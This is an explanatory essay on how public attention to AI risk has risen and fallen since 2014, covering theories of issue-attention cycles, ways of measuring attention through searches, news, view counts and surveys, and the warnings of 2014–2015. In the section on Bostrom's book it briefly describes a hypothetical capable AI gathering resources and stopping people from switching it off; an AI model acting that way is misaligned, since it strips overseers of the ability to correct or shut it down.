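# Waves of public attention to AI risk since 2014

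## Why does public attention to a danger rise and fall?

AI risk, in the broad sense, is any serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes present harms, such as biased decisions, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or sound), lost jobs and injury to children. It also includes catastrophes that have not happened. People could lose control of very capable AI systems, or such systems could cause human extinction. The gravest possibilities are usually called existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some people use "AI risk" only for the catastrophes. The difference matters because attention to the broad and narrow senses can move in opposite directions. A month of headlines about deepfakes raises attention to AI risk in the broad sense and may push extinction out of the news.

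Since 2014, the idea that AI could cause a catastrophe has reached a wide public in four waves. A wave is a period in which attention rises well above its earlier level and then declines or levels off.

- 2014–2015: a run of public warnings about advanced AI
- 2023: a public debate about extinction, after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT
- 2025: renewed attention to advanced AI
- September 2026: the widest wave so far

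Public attention to many other dangers has also risen and fallen, and social scientists were trying to explain the pattern decades before anyone worried much about AI. Their explanations differ most over why attention falls.

### Attention, concern and salience

Attention is how much people search for, read, publish or talk about a subject in a given period. Concern is how worried people say they are in surveys. Salience is how high a subject ranks against others in people's minds, for example when they vote. The three often rise together, but one can rise without the others.

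The food scare over StarLink corn in 2000 is a good example. US regulators had approved this genetically modified corn only as animal feed. A coalition of interest groups suspected that it had got into human food, sent taco shells to a laboratory, and took the positive result to a *Washington Post* reporter. Four days after the story ran, Kraft recalled its taco shells nationwide. Other companies later recalled millions of boxes of similar products, and StarLink's developer, Aventis, lost an estimated $100 million. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) reports that press attention to plant biotechnology reached a historic high. However, polls showed that public concern about the technology stayed minimal.

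Salience can differ from both because it is relative to other issues. The pollster Gallup has long asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out that the economy and foreign affairs dominate the answers so heavily that other subjects may go unmentioned even when the public is interested in them. Someone who follows every story about AI and tells a pollster that it frightens them may still name the cost of living as the most important problem.

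### The issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of rising and falling attention is *Up and Down with Ecology*, by the American economist Anthony Downs (1972). Interest in the environment had just surged in the United States, and Downs noticed that public attitudes had changed much faster than the environment had. He concluded that most domestic "crises" reflect a regular cycle of growing interest and then boredom more than changes in real conditions. The cycle has five stages, which may vary in length from issue to issue but almost always come in the same order.

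1. **The pre-problem stage.** Some highly undesirable condition exists and a few experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when people do take an interest. Downs gives racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States as examples.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Often a dramatic series of events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public suddenly aware of the problem. The alarm comes with great confidence that society can fix it soon, and without reordering itself. Downs puts this confidence down to American optimism.
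3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People gradually learn that a solution would take a lot of money and real sacrifices by large groups. Part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that millions of people benefit from. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, and Americans keep buying them because they like getting around.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and suppress the thought, and others are bored. By this time another issue is usually entering its own second stage, and its novelty gives it a stronger pull.
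5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue moves into a long twilight, with occasional flickers of interest. It does not go back to where it started, because the institutions and programmes that the surge produced tend to survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, a federal agency from the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, was still running after poverty had faded as a central issue.

Downs therefore expected problems that had been through the cycle to get more attention, effort and concern on average than problems the public had never discovered. This prediction is the easiest part of his account to check.

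Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. The ones that do generally have three features, at least to some degree. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does. He reckoned the share of sufferers at usually under 15% of the population, too few to keep everyone else's mind on the subject. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, so that any remedy takes something away from people who can resist. Third, the problem has nothing exciting about it, or has stopped being exciting. While television showed riots every night the public thought about their causes, and when the pictures stopped, interest dropped sharply. (Extinction risk from AI is already an awkward case for the first condition, since it has so far hurt nobody and would spare nobody.)

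Downs's account is appealing but rather loose. He based it on his own perception of the ecology issue and did not count anything. Peters and Hogwood also find it unclear whether the public realises the costs before or after the government acts. The order matters because, if the government acts first, the surge of interest will already have produced agencies and programmes that do not disappear on their own when interest fades. Nisbet and Huge note further criticisms from later literature, including that Downs says little about what drives the cycle, how the definition of an issue changes along the way, or how other issues compete with it. The last criticism seems a little harsh, since a rival issue does appear in his fourth stage. But Downs has the rival mostly end an interest that is already waning, while other scholars think competition causes most of the decline.

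### Crowding, cascades and sudden breaks

The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk (1988) treat public attention as a scarce resource. Societies discuss their problems in "public arenas" such as newspapers, legislatures, courts, foundations, churches and the cinema. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity. A newspaper has only so many columns, a congressional committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation has only so much money to give away. Far more problems exist than will fit, so their advocates compete for space.

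Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* sets out the five principles in Hilgartner and Bosk's model for which problems win public attention. Advocates need to present the problem dramatically and keep it fresh by linking it to current events, without repeating themselves so often that they saturate the public arena. It also helps if powerful political and economic interests take up the cause, if the problem suits the way a particular arena works, and if it touches on a broad cultural preoccupation. A problem that succeeds in one arena is then likely to spread to others, and a very few become widely famous.

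On this view, attention can collapse because another issue displaces the danger, even if the danger is the same and nobody has changed their mind about it. No one has to be discouraged by the cost of a solution, as in Downs's third and fourth stages. StarLink fits this view quite well. The story broke during a very close presidential race, and the dispute over the Florida vote count soon overshadowed any political consequences it might have had. Hilgartner and Bosk also expect a problem to return in successive waves under different definitions, because a definition that has lost its drama no longer holds attention.

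The internet has only partly removed the limit. Maratea applied the model to blogs and found that online space is practically unlimited but readers' time is not. Almost 90% of the blogs in one count got fewer than 100 hits a day, while a handful got more than 100,000, and bloggers with a cause still needed the mainstream press to notice them. Those numbers date from 2006 and the platforms have changed since, but readers' time is still limited.

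*Situation or Social Problem*, a content analysis of 475 newspaper articles about homelessness, poses a more serious challenge to the model. The articles varied in how far they presented homelessness as a social problem at all. Since not all news is about social problems, the study argues, one problem can gain coverage without another losing it. That seems right, but it qualifies the model rather than refuting it. Coverage of social problems can grow at the expense of other news only up to a point, and coverage of two dangers may rise together when there is little other news.

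Carrying capacity explains why most problems stay obscure, but it explains less about why people come to believe in a danger so quickly once it has public attention. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, begin their explanation with the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Collisions with deer killed 100 people in the United States in 1996, but the media seldom covered them, while they reported widely on industrial waste dumps. Someone who relies on the news will therefore fear the dumps more than the deer.

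An availability cascade occurs when people who use this shortcut influence one another. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, so they repeat it, and it seems more plausible still. Two motives keep the process going.

The first motive is informational. Most people cannot check whether a chemical dump is dangerous, so they reasonably go by what others appear to believe. Each person who is persuaded then adds to the evidence that the next person sees. The second motive is reputational. A resident who privately doubts the danger may keep quiet, or even join in, to avoid looking stupid or callous. Her neighbours cannot tell that she has doubts, so they treat her behaviour as further evidence of danger. Other doubters also fall silent, and she hears so few of them that she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Kuran and Sunstein see both motives in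 the late-1970s panic over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to an old chemical waste site.

Some people try to start cascades by picking striking incidents and publicising them. Kuran and Sunstein call these people availability entrepreneurs, and think that many of them, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say.

Like Downs, Kuran and Sunstein expect that attention can jump when the facts have hardly changed. Their theory also yields several predictions that his does not:

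- A consensus that rests on little information is fragile and may shift after a small shock.
- The same facts can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on how the first reports describe them. If those reports are calm, anyone who raises the alarm looks foolish and the scare never starts.
- A cascade may sweep through one group and leave the rest of the population untouched.

The theory does not require attention to fall after a set time. Kuran and Sunstein say that a mistaken belief of this kind may last indefinitely.

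Cascades can form around real dangers as well as false alarms. Most of the cases that Kuran and Sunstein discuss are scares they consider overblown, and they want to insulate regulators from them. But they also say that such campaigns often do good by rousing people from apathy, and that the mechanism can hide a serious danger as easily as it can exaggerate a small one. If global warming is a grave problem but people who say so are treated as fanatics, they write, those who agree will keep quiet and the critical mass for action will form late. The theory suggests one check, which is to compare anonymous surveys with what people say in public. The two should differ if concern for reputation is driving the talk.

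The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones link public attention to which part of government makes the decisions. They describe long periods of stability broken by sudden change, a pattern called punctuated equilibrium. During the stable periods, a small group of officials, companies and experts controls an issue, an arrangement they call a policy monopoly. Administrative agencies make the decisions, technical arguments count most, few outsiders have a say, and reporters see little to write about.

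As Nisbet and Huge summarise the research, nuclear energy, tobacco and pesticides all followed the same pattern. Each began with enthusiasm and with institutions built to help the market grow. Those institutions lost their monopoly over decisions when opponents redefined the issue in provocative, negative terms and got decisions moved out of the agencies and into openly political settings such as Congress. More people can join in there, conflict grows, and heavier coverage follows. Once politicians have settled on a temporary solution, they tend to hand the technical details back to the agencies, and conflict and coverage subside.

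This account predicts that attention will stay flat for a long time and then rise steeply, along with a change in who makes the decisions and how people describe the issue. A burst of coverage without those changes should have little effect. This is largely what happened with StarLink. Editors assigned the story mainly to business and science reporters rather than political reporters, the same people kept control of biotechnology policy, and the rules changed only incrementally.

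### A test on fifty years of government records

All of this would be more convincing with data, and Peters and Hogwood supplied some for Downs's cycle. Using the *U.S. Government Manual*, they recorded each time the federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, then sorted the 2,071 events by policy area and decade.

Almost every area had at least one clear peak decade, but how much of its activity fell in that decade varied a lot. Two thirds of the activity on the environment fell in the 1970s, whereas natural resources had only 29% in its top decade and almost as much in an earlier peak in the 1930s. Agriculture, commerce and public works peaked in the 1930s with the New Deal, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and health, energy and justice in the 1970s. No area peaked in the 1950s. Downs would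 expect issues to take turns like this, but so would Hilgartner and Bosk, and data by decade is not enough to tell their explanations apart.

Peters and Hogwood found that activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, in the areas where they could make the comparison. They had to leave out areas that peaked at the start or end of the period, because the data didn't cover both sides of those peaks. They conclude that activity falls after its peak, but not all the way back to its earlier level. This supports Downs's claim about the fifth stage.

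The figure needs some care. The five areas they name are defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation, but their own table shows education peaking in the 1970s, the last decade it covers. Their decades also differ in length. The "1930s" last under seven years and the "1970s" twelve and a half, which inflates the 1970s counts relative to earlier ones. The table below converts their counts to yearly rates for the areas that did peak in the 1940s or 1960s, including housing, which they leave off their list.

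| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Three of the five areas rose and two fell. The largest rise was in defence, which the Cold War explains at least as well as any cycle of attention does. The lasting effect looks real in some areas, such as welfare, but it doesn't always occur.

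These numbers record official action, which can continue after the public has forgotten a subject. Peters and Hogwood chose to count organisations because a new agency usually needs a law or something like one, as well as staff and a budget, so it leaves a dated record of a deliberate decision. Spending is a worse guide because it can grow without a new decision as more people qualify for a benefit. But much of the activity after a surge consists of repairs to whatever the government put together in a hurry. In commerce, replacements of existing organisations made up 38% of events in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood also find that the creation of new bodies tended to be higher after a peak than before it, so repairs don't account for all of the later activity. A count of organisations can also miss changes in what officials work on. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example,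 turned towards environmental issues without any significant change to its structure.

Peters and Hogwood compared peaks in government activity with answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question in 79 polls. Twelve policy areas appeared in both. Government activity and public attention peaked in the same decade in seven areas. Government activity peaked in the following decade in four, and it peaked first only in welfare. Peters and Hogwood call this limited support for the idea that government responds to the public. The support is limited because a decade is a very coarse unit, and because they had to infer the public's priorities for defence in the 1940s, when Gallup often asked people to name the biggest problem "other than winning the war".

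Still, it makes sense that people first start to care about something, the government then builds institutions around it, and the institutions carry on. Whether the public also stays more attentive after a wave has passed is a separate question, which has to be answered by measuring what people search for, read and tell pollsters.

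## How can public attention to AI risk be measured?

Nobody can observe public attention directly, so researchers count traces of it, such as searches, newspaper articles and views of social media posts. Surveys mostly measure concern or salience instead, although some questions come close to measuring attention by recording which dangers people think of unprompted. These measures often give different results, and a claim that attention to AI risk has doubled could refer to any of them.

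### Searches

Google Trends is free and quick, and its data go back before 2014, so it is the obvious place to start. However, it doesn't report how many people searched for something. Google takes a sample of searches, drops repeat searches by the same person within a short time, and divides the searches for a term by all searches in the same place and period. It then puts these shares on a scale from 0 to 100. As Google News Initiative, the company's programme for journalists, explains, Google does this by dividing each point on a graph by the highest point. For any month $t$, then:

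$$\text{index}_t = 100 \times \frac{n_t / N_t}{\text{highest } n/N \text{ on the graph}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of searches for the term and $N$ is the total number of searches. The made-up figures below show how this affects a rising number of searches.

| Month | Searches for the term | All searches | Share | Index on a graph of months 1–2 | Index on a graph of months 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
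| 1 | 20,000 | 100 million | 0.020% | 100 | 33 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 160 million | 0.015% | 75 | 25 |
| 3 | 96,000 | 160 million | 0.060% | – | 100 |

From month 1 to month 2, searches for the term rise by a fifth, but the index falls by a quarter because searches for everything else grew faster. If attention is scarce, as Hilgartner and Bosk argue, a share of searches is still a sensible way to measure it. But readers can't tell from the index whether more people are looking into AI risk than before.

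The last column shows a second problem. Once month 3 is on the graph, month 1 drops from 100 to 33, although nothing about month 1 has changed. A very large peak in 2026 could make the wave of 2014–2015 almost invisible on the same graph.

Interest in rare search terms is even harder to measure. Google displays 0 for terms with few searches. To protect privacy, it also adds small random fluctuations, which are most noticeable when there is little real interest. It warns that a one-off spike in a rare term may not reflect any searches.

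Even a long rise can be hard to interpret. Interest in the search terms "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks, and on 2 August dropped back to its earlier path of steady growth. Public alarm would more plausibly peak after an event and then decline gradually. One suggested cause is a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI systems, which might have led many officials and company staff to search Google for these terms. But the consultation opened a day after the jump and lasted about six weeks, not eight.

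The plateau of 2025 remains unexplained, and its cause may have nothing to do with people. Google says that automated searches occasionally stay in the data, partly because removing them would reveal to those responsible that it had detected them. Google can also change its methods. TickerTrends' *Correcting the Signal* describes jumps of the same shape that appeared at the same moment one October in searches for unrelated things, and attributes them to a change in Google's sampling or scaling. TickerTrends is a weak source because it sells search data and was advertising its own fix, but it's hard to think of a change in public interest that would produce such a pattern. A useful first check on any sudden step like the one in 2025 is whether searches for unrelated terms moved on the same days.

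The results also depend on the search term. Google Trends lets users look up an exact term or a "topic", which groups searches for the same thing across languages, spellings and names. Data for the exact term "AI risk" exclude people who type "will AI kill us all" but include compliance officers who search the term for routine paperwork.

Researchers can also read too much emotion into a search query. PCMA's *Why Is Anxiety About AI Tools Outpacing Enthusiasm?* reports a study by Cybernews and nexos.ai that tracked American searches in five categories from January to October 2025 and treated them as signs of anxiety. One of the queries under "control and regulation" was "Is AI legal?" Some people who typed it were probably anxious, while others probably just wanted to know whether they could use a chatbot at work.

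Since the index has no units, the best way to get a sense of scale is to compare a term with something familiar, as Google itself recommends. Stewart (2023) did this in *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written for the research group AI Impacts. One of the subjects was AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Over ten years, worldwide searches about it rose from about the level of "digital scent technology" to about the level of "colonization of the moon". They roughly quadrupled in the last two of those years, but Stewart couldn't tell by eye whether the release of ChatGPT had made any difference. Meanwhile, Americans were searching for ChatGPT more than for Taylor Swift. For alignment, the comparison with moon colonization is much more informative than the fourfold increase.

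Google's annual lists of trending searches do not show the scale of public attention, because Google ranks the searches by growth over the previous year, not by volume.

### News

Counts of news articles measure what editors choose to print, which can differ a lot from what readers care about, as it did in the StarLink affair. But newspaper archives go back decades and, unlike search data, let researchers read what they are counting.

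In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) measured the share of *New York Times* articles each year that had a paragraph relevant to AI. They searched more than 3 million articles, everything the newspaper published between January 1986 and May 2016, and kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", over 8,000 in all. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the paragraphs. Three people rated each one for its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism, and marked which hopes and fears from a fixed list it expressed.

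The share of articles that mentioned AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995, and rose steeply from late 2009, about five years before the first wave of warnings. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. A simple count of articles about AI would therefore have reflected a boom in the technology and been a poor measure of fear about it.

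The list of fears is more useful here. The share of AI articles that mentioned people losing control of AI more than tripled compared with the 1980s. Since AI articles were also taking up more of the newspaper, mentions of this fear must have grown even faster as a share of all its coverage.

However, Fast and Horvitz based this trend on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Because there were so few, they counted a fear as present if just one of the three readers marked it. When they tested this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught did not express that fear. Requiring two votes removed the false hits but lost 41% of the real ones. They also put fears of a "singularity", a runaway advance in technology, in which machines replace or kill people, in a separate category. Some talk of extinction may have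 ended up there, so the tripling doesn't measure fear of extinction as such.

To see whether the trend went beyond one newspaper, they trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". Mentions of losing control of AI followed a similar trend to those in the newspaper. This is some evidence of a wider trend, but people who write about AI on Reddit are not representative of the public.

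Searching an archive for a phrase takes much less work, but the result depends heavily on the phrase. For *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from around 2017. About 200 were in UK newspapers, the first in 2007, an average of roughly one a month across the entire UK press.

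"Existential risk" is a specialist's phrase, though, so a search for it misses stories about AI wiping everyone out that don't use those words. It may also include stories about AI as an existential risk to a publishing company. As journalists pick up the phrase, the count can rise even if they were already writing about the same fear in other words. The choice of outlets also affects the count. Nerlich's UK collection didn't include a BBC News summary of a prominent statement about extinction in May 2023. Her totals are raw counts, so if Nexis added newspapers over the period, some of the growth comes from those additions.

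### Views and visits

The social network X, formerly Twitter, counts a view when a post appears on a logged-in user's screen. X's *About view counts* says that seeing a post on a computer and again on a phone counts as two views, and that authors' views of their own posts count too. X's definition for developers also counts appearances on a screen, whether or not anyone reads the post. Fortune (2026) reports that a resignation post in September 2026 passed 100 million views within days. That total could come from 100 million people who each saw it once or 20 million who each saw it five times.

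View counts also leave out anyone who reads a post embedded in a news article. X shows no view counts for older posts, so they can't be used to compare recent posts with the warnings of 2014 and 2015.

Browsing records give a better idea of what people choose to read. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) analysed one month of browsing for the Pew Research Center. About six in ten participants saw an AI-written summary with their search results, but they seldom opened pages that dealt with AI in more depth. One month of data can't reveal a wave of attention, but repeating the analysis would be a good way to look for one.

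### Surveys

A pollster can ask about a specific danger (a prompted question) or let people name dangers themselves (an unprompted question). The two kinds of question produce very different results. In April 2023, three organisations asked Americans about AI: the polling company YouGov (2023), the research organisation Rethink Priorities, and the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with public awareness of extinction risks.

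| Pollster | Question, in short | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race? | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities | How much do you worry in daily life about negative effects of AI? | 28% a fair amount or more |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Which three events could cause human extinction in the next century? | 12% mentioned AI |
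| Rethink Priorities | Which of these is the most likely cause of human extinction? | 4% chose AI |

YouGov asks people how they feel about the possibility of AI causing human extinction, which they may not have been thinking about beforehand. Rethink Priorities points out that the answer could reflect how likely people think extinction is, how bad they think it would be, or how anxious they feel. The share who chose AI, 4%, is low partly because people could choose only one cause, and 42% chose nuclear war. That figure leaves out anyone who would have ranked AI second.

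Poll results also depend on the time frame in the question. Rethink Priorities reports that 44% of Americans told YouGov that extinction from AI was at least somewhat likely, in a question with no time limit. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific periods, only 9% thought it at least moderately likely in the next ten years, and 22% in the next fifty.

Rethink Priorities also tried to find out whether people were hiding their views, as Kuran and Sunstein's idea that fear for one's reputation distorts what people say would suggest. It asked respondents to guess what share of Americans would consider extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% said they considered it that likely themselves. The survey can't show whether people are a little embarrassed to admit the belief or just overestimate how common it is.

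The Observatory's unprompted question is the most useful one for tracking attention, because the Observatory has repeated it since December 2022. Respondents list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, starting with the most probable. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. As the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports, the share who mention AI has risen each time:

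- December 2022: 7%
- April 2023: 12%
- April 2024: 15%
- December 2025: 24%
- 2026: 34%

(The Observatory's report on the 2023 survey describes the first increase, from 6.9% to 12.3%, as growth of 178%. It is 78%.)

Each survey has only about 300 participants, so chance alone could move a figure by three to five points either way. The change from 12% to 15% may therefore be due to chance, but the two later changes are probably too large for that. The participants come from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and they may follow AI news more closely than most Americans do. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. The trend is more reliable than the exact percentages. A new war or pandemic could also push AI off a participant's list of three without making anyone less aware of AI.

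In YouGov's prompted polls, the share of respondents who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, and to 36% in late 2024, as the trade publication MarketingProfs reported. YouGov found it rising again after March 2025. The earlier fall came while unprompted mentions at least held steady. Perhaps the idea became familiar as it became less frightening. That would be one way for a wave of attention to have a lasting effect on the public, much as Peters and Hogwood found it can on government.

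A national average can also hide different trends among groups. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

Other survey series include no questions about catastrophe. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. These results alone show a single jump in 2023, but not the decline in attention in 2024 or its revival in 2025.

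The answer options a survey offers affect such figures. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* that 37% of respondents to Pew's latest survey chose the middle option, equally concerned and excited. A Pew researcher told 80,000 Hours in an interview that up to about a fifth of respondents choose "not sure" on some AI questions when they can. A survey without that option will record some of these people as having an opinion.

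Roser also excludes polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed. YouGov and Prolific both survey people who have signed up, which is another reason to focus more on changes in their figures than on the figures themselves.

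Measures of concern and awareness don't show how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. The events of that summer may explain some of the gap between 27% and 73%, but the wording surely explains a lot of it, because people can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen without thinking it likely.

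### Which instrument suits which question?

| Question | Best instrument | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| When did interest jump? | Google Trends | Check unrelated terms for the same jump |
| How does one wave compare with an earlier one? | Google Trends and news archives | Put both waves on one graph, and keep the search terms the same |
| What were the stories about? | Articles that people have read and labelled | Make sure there are enough of them |
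| How far did one post travel? | View counts | Don't read views as people |
| Are people worried? | A prompted question in a random sample | Compare only identical wording |
| Does the danger come to mind unaided? | An unprompted question | Trust the trend more than the level |
| Could it affect how people vote? | A question that ranks AI against other issues | Don't substitute a question about concern |

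Few of these measures cover every wave. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, and all the survey series above begin after 2020. For 2014 and 2015, the evidence is mostly search data, news articles and the occasional one-off poll.

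## What set off the warnings of 2014 and 2015?

The first wave is easiest to follow through the press, which reported a string of warnings between May 2014 and the end of 2015. Most of the people who made headlines did not work on AI. They drew on ideas that a few small organisations had developed over the previous decade with little outside attention.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In 2012 the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Nerlich recalls that some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

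Most AI researchers took little interest, but Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, elected president of their main professional association in 2007, gathered some of them at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term consequences of their work. According to *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, the participants doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which a self-improving AI quickly leaves human intelligence far behind, and thought it better to focus on nearer problems.

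Then the technology got much better. Deep learning, a method in which neural networks learn to find patterns in huge amounts of data, had frustrated researchers for decades. From about 2010, more data and cheap video-game processors made it work. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research to describe what is in a picture. Google announced a network that could write captions a month later. (Poggio replied that it didn't understand what it saw.)

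Large companies were investing in AI. In January 2014 Google acquired DeepMind, a London start-up that aimed to build general AI. The Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) puts the price at £400 million. DeepMind had just shown a system that taught itself to play seven Atari games. As a condition of the sale, it asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses of its work. So by early 2014, people who worried about advanced AI had an argument and some visible progress to point to, but few people outside the field had heard the argument.

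### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. Its news peg (the current event that gave journalists a reason to run it) was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film with Johnny Depp. Hawking wrote the article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that no physical law prevents machines from becoming better thinkers than people, and that creating AI could be the biggest event in human history and also the last. AI's effects would depend in the short term on who controlled it, and in the long term on whether anyone could control it. They wrote that if aliens announced they would arrive in a few decades, people would hardly leave the lights on and wait, but they found little serious research on AI's risks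 outside four non-profit institutes.

The article came from the small community that already existed, although the headline named only Hawking. The University of Cambridge (2014) pointed out that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of the Cambridge centre. In *Transcendence trailer*, the mathematician Häggström (2014) guessed that Tegmark had done most of the writing, because the article was so similar to an earlier text of Tegmark's.

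Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out that summer and gave the fullest version of the argument. It argued that a very capable system with almost any goal, even winning a game, would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. There might be little warning, because researchers could struggle for decades to match a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then the village idiot, and find that the next step, to a genius, is tiny. Bostrom wanted work on controlling such a system to start early because he thought it would take longer than building one. The book became a best-seller, although it is dense and concedes that many of its points are probably wrong.

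Elon Musk, who runs the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, helped by recommending the book on Twitter in early August and adding that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Thousands of people shared the post or marked it as a favourite, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* (2014). ABC News published Newcomb's *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014) on its site before the book was on sale in the United States. Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (2014) quoted the post correctly, but its headline replaced "AI" with "robots".

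Musk went further on 24 October, at an aerospace conference at MIT. Answering an audience question about AI, he called it probably the "biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour national and perhaps international regulation. "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," he added. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported these remarks and his investment in an AI company, which he had made partly to keep an eye on the field. Its headline featured the existential threat, and Kedmey's (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, featured the demon. Neither headline mentioned regulation, the only action Musk had suggested.

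Hawking's best-known warning also came in answer to a question about something else. In December the BBC asked him about his new speech system, which used a simple form of AI that learned to predict his next word. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" because it would redesign itself ever faster and people, limited by slow evolution, could not keep up. *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, the BBC's article, led with the warning but also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had created a chatbot and expected people to stay in charge for a "decently long time".

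### The January letter and its headlines

As far as the record shows, the remarks about demons and the end of the human race were not planned as part of a campaign. The press treated the open letter of January 2015, which was planned, worse than it treated those remarks.

About 70 people met in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark and Tallinn had helped to found. The organisers kept reporters out so that researchers could speak freely. The institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), followed on 11 January. The one-page letter welcomes progress in AI, raises the hope of ending disease and poverty, and recommends more research on making AI systems do what people want. It does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", though the longer research document attached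 to it discusses superintelligence.

Statt (2015) opened *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, his report for the technology site CNET, with a sociopathic supercomputer that might enslave humanity. The BBC chose the headline *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, although the letter's signatories wanted more research and had not offered to restrain any. The news agency AFP used an accurate headline, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015).

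Popular Science accused journalists of lying to their readers in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Bart Selman of Cornell, who had contributed to the Future of Life Institute's open letter on AI, told the magazine that the institute's letter was partly meant to calm the talk of AI taking over, which was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, a founder of the institute, was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence.

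The accusation goes too far. The BBC's headline was bad, but its article summarised the letter fairly, including its discussion of unemployment, before repeating Hawking's December quotation. The institute did exist to reduce risks that could wipe out humanity. On 15 January Musk gave it $10 million for research and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover. *Popular Science* then added a note admitting that it had perhaps underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

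I think the better explanation is that the letter was general enough for people who disagreed to sign it.

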